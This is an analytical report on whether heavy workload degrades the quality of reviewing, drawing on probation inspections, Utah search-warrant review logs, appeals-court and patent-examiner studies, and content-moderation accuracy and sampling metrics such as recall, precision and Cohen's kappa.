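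The evidence on Greater Manchester is less specific. It was one of the first six regions in the inspectorate's public protection programme. In its combined findings for the six, the inspectorate reported stronger leadership but frequently insufficient casework, "particularly in risk assessment, analysis, implementation, and review". These findings cannot show whether Greater Manchester did better than the other five.

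| Region | Scorecard 2024–25 | Scorecard 2025–26 | Inspectors' findings on casework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wales | Good | Good | No local unit good; public protection the weakest area |
| Greater Manchester | Good | Good | One of six regions where casework was frequently insufficient |
| South Central | Improvement required | Improvement required | Assessment sufficient for others' safety in 34% of 56 cases |
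| North East | Inadequate | Improvement required | No local unit good; public protection the weakest area |
| Kent, Surrey and Sussex | Inadequate | Inadequate | Improved, but under half of 56 cases sufficient on assessment or delivery |
| London | Inadequate | Inadequate | Weaknesses at all four stages in 102 cases |

The figures for Kent, Surrey and Sussex come from inspection findings that Webster summarises. In 2024–25 Wales was two grades above the North East on the scorecard, yet no local unit in either region reached "good" when inspectors visited. The scorecard may still rank regions sensibly, but a region near the top isn't necessarily keeping people safe.

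A weighted total can produce this result even though it includes quality. Suppose audits made up 30 per cent of the marks. A region with full marks on everything else would already have 70 per cent and would need only 11 per cent of the audit marks to reach "good". The real weights differ, and no region has full marks elsewhere, but any average allows work done on time to compensate for poor judgement. An organisation could prevent this by requiring a minimum audit score for a good rating.

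The inspection samples are also too small for fine comparisons. With 56 cases, chance alone could move South Central's 34 per cent by about 12 points in either direction. Inspectors sampled at least five cases from each local unit in the programme, which is enough to find problems across a region but not to rank its offices.

### The 2021 study of caseloads

These comparisons show that completion and quality can differ, but they don't show that workload is the reason. Ball and colleagues had better data on workload because inspectors recorded how many cases each officer held. The study draws on 3,308 inspected cases and 1,972 interviews with frontline staff from June 2018 to June 2019, when seven public divisions and 21 private companies shared probation work. Quality, measured across all 12 summary judgements combined, was clearly lower where officers managed more than 50 cases. Staff and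 senior managers also agreed that 50 to 60 cases was the most anyone could manage well.

The table shows results by caseload size from an earlier analysis of the same inspections, *Impact of organisational inputs upon the quality of delivery (probation services)* (Kenton and Moore, 2020).

| Cases held | Officers who found their workload manageable | Sentence carried out effectively, with a focus on engaging the person | Work effectively supported the safety of others |
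|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 88% | 90% | 66% |
| 21–30 | 68% | 86% | 61% |
| 31–40 | 57% | 85% | 62% |
| 41–50 | 50% | 79% | 54% |
| 51–60 | 40% | 72% | 45% |
| 61–70 | 30% | 72% | 47% |
| 71 or more | 23% | 68% | 37% |

The quality of work on safety fell almost as much between the 31–40 and 41–50 caseload bands as it did when caseloads passed 50, so 50 is a rough guide, not a sharp cutoff. Among inspected cases, the share judged sufficient fell by about a quarter between the 31–40 and 61–70 bands. This is a smaller decline than in the time model, where an officer with 64 cases caught half as many faults as she did with 40. The two measures aren't equivalent, and real officers can give more attention to the cases that worry them.

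Workload may not explain all of this pattern. Two-thirds of the private companies' staff held more than 50 cases, compared with 5 per cent of public staff, and the public divisions supervised the people who posed a high risk of serious harm. Inspectors judged that the work supported others' safety in 68 per cent of high-risk cases but only 19 per cent of low-risk ones. Because the private companies had both large caseloads and low-risk cases, a raw comparison of caseloads is partly a comparison of employers and kinds of case.

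Kenton and Moore dealt with this problem by using regression, which estimates how closely one factor is related to a result when other factors are equal. They considered each supervised person's age, gender, ethnicity, type of sentence, likelihood of reoffending and risk of serious harm, together with the officer's grade, caseload and answers to 17 questions about work. They added the most significant factors one at a time and later removed any that no longer contributed enough. They ran the analysis for three of the inspectors' judgements, and the results differed.

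Caseload remained a factor in whether officers carried out the sentence effectively. Each extra case reduced the odds of a positive judgement by about 1 per cent. For an officer in the 41–50 band, taking on 20 more cases would lower the chance of a positive judgement from 79 to roughly 76 per cent, less than half the drop in the raw figures.

For work to help people stop offending, officers' views of their workload mattered more than the number of cases they held. Inspectors judged the work positively in 64 per cent of cases where the officer found the workload manageable, and in 53 per cent where the officer did not. After the adjustments, the odds of a positive judgement were about 1.4 times as high when the officer found the workload manageable.

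Caseload and manageability both dropped out of the analysis of others' safety, the judgement closest to catching faults. The factors that remained were the supervised person's risk levels, whether officers felt they had the necessary skills, and whether they had effective relationships with other agencies. The odds of a positive judgement were more than six times as high when those relationships were effective.

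This result weakens the case that workload causes officers to miss risks, but doesn't refute it. Calling the police or attending a meeting with children's services takes time, so a heavy workload could damage safety by leaving officers with poorer relationships with these agencies. An analysis that compares officers with equally good relationships would hide that effect. The method also tends to keep only one of several factors that rise and fall together. However, the listed controls do not include whether the officer worked for a private company or the public service, so even the associations that remained may partly reflect how the companies operated.

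Officers' accounts fit the idea that judgement declines before task completion does. One told Ball and colleagues that he or she could "do the basics but have no time to dig into the detail". Others said their role was becoming a box-ticking exercise. These quotations show which part of the work officers believed they were giving up, but not how many faults anyone missed.

### Officers at 118 per cent of capacity

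HMPPS measures workload with a tool that assigns time to each officer's cases and allows for travel, training, sickness and holidays. In 2024–25, probation officers averaged 118 per cent of capacity, according to the National Audit Office. When Ball and colleagues wrote, the service treated an individual officer's workload as excessive if it was more than 110 per cent over four weeks. The 2024–25 average was above that level.

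The true figure may be higher. *Probation services pushed to the brink of collapse in England and Wales*, from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, says recent findings suggest officers were working well above 118 per cent. In 2024, HMPPS found that it had underestimated the staff needed to supervise sentences by about a third, or 5,400 full-time posts. If it did so because tasks take longer than it had assumed, a workload tool with the same assumptions would make officers look less busy than they are.

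In South Central, workload measures suggested that most grades had reasonable workloads, but many staff told inspectors that theirs were unmanageable. Either the tool omitted some of their work, or staff were struggling for other reasons, such as cases they lacked the training to handle. A senior official had told Ball and colleagues that the tool was meant to compare staff with one another and could not show whether somebody had too much work. On that view, an average of 118 per cent is a reason to investigate how officers spend their time, but not a precise measure of how overloaded they are.

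### When the supervisors are overloaded too

Senior probation officers are supposed to catch what the officers they manage miss, for example by reading risk assessments carefully. With enough time, they might compensate for a decline in those officers' work. But staff shortages make their own job harder too, because they have more inexperienced staff to support and more vacancies to cover.

In a hypothetical office, officers catch 60 per cent of faults and managers catch half of the rest, so 20 per cent get past both. If both detection rates fall by 20 percentage points, to 40 and 30 per cent, the share missed more than doubles to 42 per cent. An organisation that only counted countersignatures would not detect this change as long as managers kept signing.

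The senior probation officers in the inspectorate's 2024 inspection were in a similar position, although inspectors also blamed confusion over policy, which a lighter workload would not remove. Ball and colleagues reanalysed a 2019 survey of 266 senior probation officers, in which one wrote that they "have an impossible job" and that the service relied on people working beyond their paid hours.

Later inspections assessed the oversight itself. In South Central, inspectors judged management oversight insufficient in almost two-thirds of cases and described senior probation officers' capacity as stretched. In London, operational pressure limited managers' opportunities to observe staff, coach them and discuss cases reflectively. Some officers there no longer routinely discussed risk decisions with a manager, so nobody had a chance to correct them.

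HM Inspectorate of Probation's *National findings* (September 2026) extends this account to the whole service. Management oversight "remained inconsistent", and managers did not always find weaknesses in public protection work or deal with them rigorously enough. The inspectorate concluded that staffing problems, inexperience and the pace of change had contributed to "an over-reliance on procedural compliance at the expense of confident professional judgement". It also criticised performance frameworks that put compliance with process ahead of the quality of practice. These conclusions are the inspectorate's interpretation of casework and interviews, and it did not compare similar offices with and without such frameworks.

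A national framework lets overloaded offices suspend some activities, and every local unit in London was using it. Some staff there appeared to believe it prevented them from doing extra work, even when somebody's safety required it. They could follow the framework correctly and still leave a risk unaddressed. In South Central, some staff said they concentrated on following the process because they feared a serious further offence.

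### What else could explain poor casework

Inexperience is the strongest alternative to workload as an explanation for poor performance. An inexperienced officer may not recognise a warning sign, however long she has to study the file. HMPPS names inexperience and shortages of qualified staff as major causes of poor performance. The National Audit Office found that the share of staff with four years' service or less rose from 28 per cent in March 2021 to 38 per cent in March 2025. According to the Public Accounts Committee, the vacancy rate among probation officers rose from 14 to 21 per cent over roughly the same period.

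London's trainees provide some evidence for this. Inspectors found poor risk management among them, although services often give trainees smaller caseloads. If workload were the only cause, their cases should have been among the better ones. But trainees also depend on managers to teach them, and inspectors found that they did not consistently get enough support or supervision. Their errors could therefore reflect their managers' workload.

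Staff may not be able to report their own lack of skill, either. In the 2018–19 interviews, 91 per cent of officers said they had the skills, ability and knowledge their cases required. Years later, inspectors in South Central met officers whose confidence exceeded their understanding of basic public protection work. The regression result on skills is harder to interpret because it relies on officers' own assessments of their skills.

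The work had also become more difficult. Between June 2021 and December 2024, the share of cases that only a qualified probation officer could handle rose from 12 to 22 per cent. That increases workload even when the caseload is stable, as it roughly was until 2025. The caseload has since grown. *JiN Pocketbook* (2026), a compilation of official justice statistics, reports 258,332 people on probation in March 2026, about 7 per cent more than a year earlier, while the number of staff rose by 3.5 per cent. More time or experience would not solve the problem of delays in getting information from the police, because officers can't analyse arrests they don't know about.

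These causes also reinforce one another. Several officers told Ball and colleagues that stress had made them consider leaving, and those who leave take their experience with them and pass their cases to colleagues. To separate the effects of workload from those of inexperience, researchers would need to follow the same officers as their workloads rose and fell, and have inspectors judge their cases at each point. The 2018–19 study interviewed each officer about only one case, so it could compare busy officers with less busy ones but couldn't show how the same officer's casework changed with workload.

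## Review times, approval rates and busy periods in courts and patent offices

In courts and patent offices, the same people make many similar decisions and a computer logs each one, which makes it easier to follow a reviewer over time. The logs show how long reviews take and how often they end in approval. Very short reviews and very high approval rates look like signs of carelessness, and a large study of search warrants in Utah shows how far they support that conclusion.

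### Three minutes for a search warrant

In the United States, police generally need a warrant to search a home. An officer sets out the evidence in a sworn statement, called an affidavit, and a judge decides whether it shows probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the search will find evidence of a crime. The suspect doesn't know about the application and nobody argues against it, so the judge is the main safeguard before the search.

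*Unwarranted Warrants* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed 33,465 warrant applications that officers submitted to 119 Utah judges between March 2017 and January 2020. The state's electronic system logged, to the second, when the officer submitted each application, when the judge first opened it, when the judge decided, and when the officer served the warrant. The researchers obtained the log through a public records request.

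Court records rarely show when an application was first opened, and the study depends on that time. Logs of only the submission and decision times can be used to measure timeliness but not review time, because the interval between them includes the wait before review. If an application arrives while a judge is in a hearing, and she signs it an hour later after looking at it for 40 seconds, her record is the same as if she had studied it for an hour.

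Half of all reviews took about three minutes or less. The median was 2 minutes 50 seconds for approvals and 6 minutes 54 seconds for denials, and one approval in ten took less than a minute. Judges approved 93 per cent of applications at the first submission and 98 per cent after officers had revised and resubmitted some of them. These percentages exclude applications that officers withdrew. With withdrawals counted, the rates are 90 and 97 per cent, according to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell. Counting withdrawals matters because officers may withdraw applications that they expect to fail.

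Judges who saw early results suggested harmless reasons for the quick approvals, and the researchers tested several of them. Warrants for blood samples from suspected drunk drivers are short, formulaic and urgent, but leaving them out raised the median approval time by only 21 seconds. Leaving out resubmissions, which a judge may already know, raised it by three seconds. When the researchers removed affidavits that were nearly identical to others, the median fell slightly.

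### Inferring incomplete reading

De Figueiredo and colleagues compared the time judges took to approve each affidavit with the time needed to read it, estimated from its word count. Adults read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute on average, but judges probably read legal documents faster, so the researchers assumed speeds from 350 to 650 words a minute. They concluded that judges had skimmed or only partly read at least half of the affidavits they approved.

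In some cases, the judge almost certainly did not read the full application. One officer submitted an affidavit of nearly 2,700 words to justify a night-time search in which police could enter without knocking, and the judge approved it in 46 seconds. Reading the affidavit at 650 words a minute would take more than four minutes.

The typical approval is harder to interpret. The median affidavit had 979 words, and reading it in the median approval time requires about 350 words a minute, which is fast but possible. Much of that text is standard wording or describes the officer's qualifications. The researchers used a language model to isolate the facts of each case, which had a median length of 465 words. A judge who read only those facts could have finished in the median approval time at about 165 words a minute, which is slower than ordinary reading.

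For approvals that took a minute or less, excluding drunk-driving cases and resubmissions, the median length was 1,008 words and the median review time was 43 seconds, which implies a reading speed of about 1,400 words a minute. Counting only the facts, the speed is about 610 words a minute, which is within the range for skimming. Dividing one median by another gives only a rough estimate, the language model tended to omit some relevant text, and judges used part of the time to prepare the warrant. The data are therefore stronger evidence that judges often skipped text than that they often skipped the facts.

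Another argument is that longer affidavits should take longer to review. The correlation between length and review time was only 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. De Figueiredo said in UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* that this "suggests [judges] are only doing a perfunctory reading". But a few extreme values can hide a relationship in a correlation, and the data included approvals that appeared to take up to 43 hours, perhaps because a judge had opened an application and left it.

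Medians are less sensitive to such cases. The table gives them for warrants that involved a single type of crime, leaving out pure drug cases because there were only 31. The last column is the length divided by the time.

| Type of crime | Median length (words) | Median approval time | Implied words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1 min 58 s | 335 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3 min 22 s | 341 |
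| Violent | 1,190 | 3 min 17 s | 362 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3 min 49 s | 371 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3 min 25 s | 411 |

Warrant types with longer affidavits generally took longer to review, and the implied reading speed varied much less than the length. The researchers thought that most of these times were still too similar to reflect the differences in length. But in their own regression, which controlled for the type of warrant, the judge's background, the district and the date, every ten extra words added about one second. Judges seem to have spent more time on longer affidavits, even if many did not read every word.

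### Why fast approval may not be poor review

A high approval rate may mean that most applications are good. Officers want quick approval, so they have reason to learn what judges expect, and prosecutors check some applications beforehand. Probable cause is also a fairly low standard. The flag-rate formula cannot confirm or rule out this explanation, because nobody knows how many of the applications were faulty. Utah did not keep the text of denied applications, so the researchers couldn't check whether the denials were correct.

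The researchers read 231 randomly selected warrants that judges had approved and found several with weak grounds. In one case, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat and asked for DNA samples from two people, without giving facts to show why they needed them. The researchers also read 40 of the warrants approved within a minute. One, approved in 39 seconds, allowed police to seize a "rose gold iPhone" but did not identify its owner or location.

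These examples show that judges approved some faulty warrants, but the researchers did not publish a count of the faulty warrants in either sample or compare the share of faults among fast and slow approvals. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the judges would have caught more faults by taking longer.

Comparing judges is more informative, because it doesn't require knowing the true number of faults. In one district, the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. Some judges approved nearly everything, while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80 per cent. If they received similar applications, they must have applied different standards, although the figures don't show whose were right.

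Several officers told the researchers that they sometimes waited for a more favourable judge to come on duty, so the judges may not have received similar applications. This probably makes the judges look more alike than they are. If officers save weak applications for lenient judges, those judges have high approval rates despite having more reason to refuse.

Recorded review times can also overstate or understate how long a judge spent on an application. They ran from opening to decision, so they included any interruption but would miss reading the judge had done earlier, for example in a related application from the same investigation. Some judges said the software had logged them out in the middle of a review. The researchers found no sign that this had restarted the clock, but acknowledged that their version of the data might not show it.

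### Did busy judges review faster?

De Figueiredo and colleagues mention heavy dockets as a likely influence on warrant review, but they did not test whether judges worked faster when they had more to do. Their regressions included the judge's background, the length of the affidavit, the district, and the date and time, but not the number of applications waiting or the judge's other work. Submissions rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 37 a day in 2019, but the researchers did not relate this increase to review times.

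Its figures do allow a crude check of whether judges review warrants faster when they receive more of them. Judges in the Third District, which includes Salt Lake City, reviewed 15,953 applications during the study, or about 15 a day. Judges in the Seventh District reviewed 671, or about two every three days. Each district typically had one judge on call at a time, so the judge on duty in the Third District received far more applications. Yet the median approval time was around 2 minutes 50 seconds in both districts.

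Fifteen three-minute reviews also take only 45 minutes, so warrants alone would not have filled a judge's day. This doesn't rule out overload, because on-call judges also had to handle arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions, and those in quieter districts may have had other duties. But the speed could also come from habit or from a shared view of how much time a warrant deserves.

An older study that the researchers cite also found short reviews. Observers watched 84 warrant proceedings in 1980, long before the electronic system, and recorded a median length of 2 minutes 12 seconds. In Utah, reviews were about 13 seconds shorter for each additional year a judge had served, which could mean that experienced judges were more skilled or that they had become less attentive.

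### How a busy period can isolate workload

Busy and less busy reviewers can differ in more than workload. In probation, for example, officers with large caseloads also tended to have different employers and different kinds of case. Comparing the same institution at busy and quiet times removes many of those differences, but not changes that happen over time for other reasons, such as a new law or new judges.

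Researchers therefore look for a *natural experiment*, in which an outside event adds work for one group but not for another. In an invented example, an appeals court overturns 20 per cent of the decisions it reviews before a surge of cases and 15 per cent during it. Over the same period, the rate in courts without a surge falls from 20 to 18 per cent. The busy court's rate falls by five percentage points and the others' by two, so the surge is estimated to have lowered the rate by three points. This estimate is sound only if the busy court's rate would also have fallen by two points without the surge, and if the surge didn't change the quality of the decisions under review.

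### Appeals courts flooded with immigration cases

Twelve regional federal appeals courts in the United States, known as circuits, review decisions by lower courts and some government agencies. After the September 2001 attacks, the government sped up its internal handling of deportation appeals, and from 2002 many more of these cases reached the circuits. Most went to the two circuits that cover New York and the West Coast. Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, reports that the caseloads of these two circuits rose by more than 40 per cent, while the others were barely affected.

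Huang measured the effect of the surge on civil appeals from ordinary trial courts, on subjects ranging from banking to civil rights, rather than on the immigration cases themselves. The agency's faster procedures might have changed the quality of its decisions, so a change in how often appeals judges overturned them could reflect the cases rather than the judges' workload. The surge gave trial judges in the civil cases no obvious reason to make fewer mistakes, and Huang compared the affected circuits with the others to account for nationwide changes.

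The two flooded circuits began to overturn trial courts' civil decisions less often. Part of the fall occurred because they became more willing to dismiss appeals before a panel of judges considered them in full, but the rate also fell among appeals that did reach a panel. Each appeal still ended in a valid ruling. A count of completed appeals would not show the change, because it includes decisions that were upheld as well as those that were overturned.

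When an appeals court overturns a decision, it is in effect flagging an item. Unlike the Utah figures, Huang's design gives reason to think that the share of appealed decisions with faults stayed roughly the same while the share overturned fell. Huang interprets the fall as growing deference to trial courts. In signal detection terms, the judges had probably raised their threshold, so they would have missed more faults but also wrongly overturned fewer sound decisions. Other judges would have to decide the same appeals again to show how much of each occurred.

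A change in the mix of appeals could also explain part of the result. If the surge caused long delays, some people with strong cases might have settled instead of waiting, and a smaller share of the remaining appeals would have deserved to succeed. Because only two circuits had the surge, an unrelated change in either one, such as a new way of screening appeals, could also greatly affect the comparison.

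Caplow (2012), in *After the Flood*, argues that federal judges found fault with immigration hearings and rulings increasingly often because they read so many of them. The agency's decisions may have become worse, or judges may have become better at recognising failings they saw repeatedly. A manager who checked only the type of case that had surged might therefore conclude that reviewers had become more vigilant. Huang found reduced scrutiny in a different type of case, which had not surged.

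### Patent examiners who get less time after promotion

A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new and different enough from what already exists to be patented. According to Frakes and Wasserman, US examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application. The patent office sets the expected time based on the technology and the examiner's pay grade, assuming that senior staff need less. Wasserman told a Senate committee that each promotion cuts the allotted hours by roughly 10 to 15 per cent. After the five promotions from grade GS-7 to grade GS-14, an examiner has about half as long for the same kind of application.

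Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these cuts to study the effect of review time. They followed individual examiners through successive promotions, a kind of comparison that the probation research lacked. Earlier work by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat, described by the law blog Written Description (2014), had found that experienced examiners grant more patents. One possible reason was that strict examiners tended to leave, so those who stayed were more lenient from the start. Following the same examiners avoids this problem.

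After promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that the data covered 1.4 million applications and that the grant rate was 29 per cent higher at grade GS-14 than at GS-7. Patent Progress (2018) puts the same difference at 20 per cent. The difference is large either way, and the two figures would agree if the 20 meant percentage points, for example a rise from 69 to 89 per cent of applications.

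The examiners still met the formal requirements. Each application received an examination and a decision, and examiners who finished within the shorter allotment did what the office asked. Under a metric based on meeting the allotted time, a 19-hour examination would count as a failure if the examiner's new allotment was 16 hours.

The time cuts led to more approvals, probably because the patent office must by law presume that an application meets the requirements. An examiner who wants to reject it must find and explain a reason, and if she runs out of time before finding one, she grants the patent. Where applicants must instead prove eligibility, lack of time might produce wrongful refusals. A manager should therefore check which decision takes less work to justify before treating a rising approval rate as a warning sign.

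The extra patents may have been valid. When examiners become more lenient, the additional applications they grant are likely to be borderline, and so worse than average even if they deserve protection. Concluding that time pressure caused mistakes also requires assuming that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly.

Experience is the main rival explanation for the increase in grants. A promoted examiner has had more practice and may recognise a sound application sooner. The time allotment depends on grade, not years of service, so comparing examiners in the same grade with different amounts of experience can help separate the effect of experience from that of shorter time. If the grant rate jumps at promotion but changes little between promotions, experience alone is an unlikely cause. In a 2017 comment to the patent office, Frakes and Wasserman present results grouped in this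 way, but caution that separating experience from promotion is very difficult, especially in the lower grades, where examiners often stay only briefly. Promotion can also bring less supervision, so the shorter time may not fully explain even a sudden jump.

Huang's study and the patent study have different weaknesses. Changes in the mix of civil appeals could affect Huang's result, but greater experience is unlikely to explain it, because only the flooded circuits changed. Experience is a serious concern in the patent study, but a single local event is unlikely to explain the pattern there, because the study covered many promotions at different times. Both studies found that reviewers intervened less when time was scarce, so together they provide stronger evidence that workload is the cause than either does alone.

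### When the deadline is the pressure

Research on a deadline for judges tests a timeliness metric more directly. US federal trial courts publish a "six-month list" of motions that each judge has left undecided for more than six months. A judge who wants to stay off the list has a reason to decide quickly as the deadline approaches, even if the caseload has not changed.

In the warrant study, de Figueiredo and colleagues cite two studies of this list. In 2020, de Figueiredo and other co-authors found that judges decided faster when a deadline was near and appeared to make more mistakes. In a 2023 manuscript, the legal scholar Jonathan Petkun also found that the deadline increased speed. De Figueiredo and colleagues call Petkun's results on mistakes "mixed" in one footnote of the warrant study, but say in another that the speed probably reduced quality. The deadline's effect on speed is therefore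 clearer than its effect on the quality of decisions.

Differences in difficulty complicate such comparisons. A judge may decide easy motions early and leave hard ones until the deadline. Last-minute decisions would then contain more mistakes even if the judge took equal care over every motion. A researcher needs to compare motions of similar difficulty, or find some that fell close to a deadline by chance.

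### Making the comparison with ordinary records

An organisation that logs its reviews can look for the same pattern without rechecking any items. It needs busy periods unrelated to the quality of the work, such as days when a colleague is ill, and a rota that prevents staff from choosing who reviews what. It can then compare each reviewer's flag rate and review time on busy and quiet days. If the items are similar and a reviewer flags a smaller share of them on busy days, workload is a plausible cause.

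This takes a lot of data when flags are rare. In Utah, judges denied about 6 per cent of applications at the first submission. If that rate fell to 4.5 per cent on busy days, an analyst would need about 3,500 applications from busy days and as many from quiet ones to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the fall. A judge who handled 15 a day would take more than 230 busy days to reach that number, so the analyst would have to combine results from many judges.

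The comparison also measures only the change between quiet and busy days, so it would not reveal a reviewer who misses half of all faults on both.

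## Re-checking decisions in content moderation

If a reviewer misses half of all faults on both busy and quiet days, somebody has to decide some of her items a second time to detect it. Companies that moderate online content do this routinely. Their moderators handle so many posts that rechecking a small fraction still provides plenty of decisions to compare.

### From the queue to the accuracy score

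A post usually enters a moderator's queue because a user reported it or software flagged it. The moderator compares it with the platform's rules and chooses an outcome, such as leaving it up, removing it or passing it to a specialist. Later, a quality checker makes the decision again for a sample of these posts. The moderator's accuracy score is the share of sampled decisions that the checker considers correct.

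Moderators in India whom a researcher interviewed routinely received about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland (2025). That leaves about 19 seconds per item without breaks. The researcher said that moderators commonly chose whichever decision took the least time. Interviews can't show how many rule-breaking posts the moderators missed as a result.

Public information about targets comes mostly from companies that sell services to the industry. Sutherland, an outsourcing company, claims in *Social Media Giant Gets 60% Faster Moderation & 98% QA Accuracy* that its moderators regularly beat a 98 per cent accuracy target in quality checks, and in *Re-Engineering Content Moderation for Speed, Quality, and Cost Efficiency* that another team resolved every ticket within the target handling time. Harver, which sells recruitment tests, calls accuracy and speed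 the "two critical KPIs" (key performance indicators) in *World’s First Content Moderator Assessment For $7.5B Content Moderation Services Market*. Nobody outside the companies has verified these marketing claims, but they indicate which figures clients want to see.

### Why 98 per cent can be a poor score

An accuracy score is a poor measure of the quality of judgement when few posts break the rules. The table shows three hypothetical moderators who each judge 10,000 posts, of which 2 per cent break the rules.

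| Moderator | Rule-breaking posts removed (of 200) | Sound posts wrongly removed (of 9,800) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate of 80% | 160 | 98 | 98.6% |
| Hit rate of 40% | 80 | 98 | 97.8% |
| Leaves everything up | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |

When the hit rate halves, accuracy falls by only 0.8 percentage points, because the 9,800 acceptable posts account for most of the score. A moderator who leaves every post up without reading any meets a 98 per cent target and scores higher than one who still catches 40 per cent of the violations.

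Sampling makes the fall even harder to see. A manager would need to check about 4,300 random decisions from before the decline and another 4,300 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in accuracy. She would need only about 25 rule-breaking posts from each period to detect the fall in the hit rate, and a random sample of 1,250 posts should contain about that many. She could therefore learn more from a smaller sample by counting the two kinds of error separately.

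Accuracy is more informative in a queue where many posts break the rules. If 30 per cent do, as might happen when moderators see only posts that several users have reported, the same decline lowers accuracy from 93.3 to 81.3 per cent. An accuracy target therefore means little unless the company also states what share of posts in the queue break the rules.

The same problem appears in real figures for automated moderation. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the figures that eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 for its automated systems but a *recall* (hit rate) of 0.52. Both can be true if Facebook rounded its accuracy to two decimal places and fewer than about 1 per cent of posts broke the rules.

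YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.989 and a recall of 0.0015 for users' posts. If both figures describe the same posts, a system that removed nothing would have had almost the same accuracy. But YouTube's recall for advertisements was 0.9996, and Trujillo and colleagues question whether the two recall figures are comparable. The low recall may reflect how YouTube calculated it rather than how much its systems missed.

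### Counting misses and wrongful removals separately

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, recommend reporting recall together with *precision*, the share of removed posts that broke the rules. Precision alone would not be enough, because a moderator who removes only the ten most blatant of 200 rule-breaking posts has perfect precision but a recall of 5 per cent.

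Precision takes fairly little work to estimate, because a checker only has to look at removed posts. Recall takes a lot of work, because the missed posts are scattered among everything that stayed up. Wei and colleagues showed in a simulation that the search for missed posts is more efficient with *stratified sampling*, in which software first sorts posts into groups by how suspicious they look.

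Suppose moderators left up a million posts, and software rates 10,000 of them as suspicious. Of these, 3,000 break the rules, as do about 100 of the other 990,000. A random sample of 1,000 posts would contain about three that break the rules, too few for a reliable estimate. A sample of 500 suspicious posts and 500 others would contain about 150, and the company could scale up the result for each group separately. However, the 500 others would probably include none that break the rules, so if the software didn't recognise a new kind of abuse, this sample might not reveal it either.

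A single hit rate can also hide a decline in detection of the most serious cases. In the invented example below, a hurried moderator gets better at removing spam, which she can recognise at a glance, and worse at recognising threats, which often depend on the surrounding conversation.

| Type of post | Number that break the rules | Removed before | Removed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 150 | 125 | 135 |
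| Harassment | 40 | 27 | 23 |
| Threats of violence | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 160 | 160 |

Her overall hit rate is 80 per cent in both periods, but she now misses eight threats out of ten instead of two. A company that wants to detect this change has to check extra posts in the severe categories, because a random sample of 1,000 posts would contain only one threat.

### Making the second judgement independent

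All these rates depend on who decides the right answer. The second reviewer should not see the first decision, and should have the same evidence and use the same version of the rules as the first reviewer. If the evidence or rules differ, a disagreement may only mean that the rules changed or that the second reviewer saw a reply posted after the first decision.

Even with these precautions, two reviewers will agree on most posts because most posts are harmless. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, adjusts for this:

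kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Expected agreement is how often two reviewers would agree if each removed posts at their usual rate but chose them at random. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. The table applies kappa to two reviewers who judge the same 10,000 posts, with 2 per cent prevalence, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and independent errors.

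| | Both have a hit rate of 80% | Both have a hit rate of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Posts each reviewer removes | 258 | 178 |
| Posts both remove | 129 | 33 |
| Observed agreement | 97.4% | 97.1% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 95.0% | 96.5% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.17 |

Simple agreement hardly changes when both reviewers deteriorate, but kappa falls by about two-thirds. Kappa also depends on how common violations are. Reviewers with the hit rate and false-alarm rate in the first column would have a kappa of 0.70 if 30 per cent of posts broke the rules. A company should therefore not compare kappa for a spam queue with kappa for a queue where violations are rare.

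Reviewers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because some faults are obvious and others are subtle. A quality checker who also has 19 seconds per post will tend to miss the same faults as the moderator. If both notice only the 80 most obvious of 200 faults, the check finds no misses, and the moderator appears to have a hit rate of 100 per cent when the true figure is 40 per cent. Kappa would also be very high. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (Google Research, 2023) states in its abstract that human error and subjective measurement are inherent in many audit procedures.

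Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can estimate the total number of faults from the overlap between two reviewers' findings, but it can make hurried reviewers look more thorough. If two reviewers find 160 faults each and 128 of these are the same, the estimated total is 160 × 160 ÷ 128, or 200, and each appears to catch 80 per cent. If hurry reduces their findings to 80 each, with 70 in common, the estimate falls to 91 and each appears to catch 88 per cent. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, reject the method as a way to combine audits with appeals because obvious errors are more likely to turn up in both.

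It is therefore safer to give checkers more time than moderators and to log how long they spend. The person who settles disagreements should understand the rules well, have time to look at the context and not know which reviewer made which decision. That person should also see some of the posts on which the reviewers agreed. In the second column of the table, both reviewers leave up 72 of the 200 rule-breaking posts, and someone who saw only disputes would see none of these.

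### When the rules are unclear

Reviewers may disagree because the rule is ambiguous rather than because one of them was careless. Two people who have read the same joke attentively can differ over whether it "dehumanises" a group. If reviewers record the rule and the evidence behind each decision, the person who settles disputes can distinguish this kind of disagreement from one that arose because a reviewer missed a slur in a video. More time would help reviewers catch the slur, but they would need a clearer rule to agree about the joke.

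Agreement can also be high because everyone has learned the same mistake. *Towards a Better Modqueue* (2024), a study of volunteer moderators, treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, since a decision that several moderators support is more likely to fit the community's rules. This is reasonable when the moderators decide independently. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that if the original system, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all misread a policy in the same way, measured quality will be too high and few appeals will succeed.

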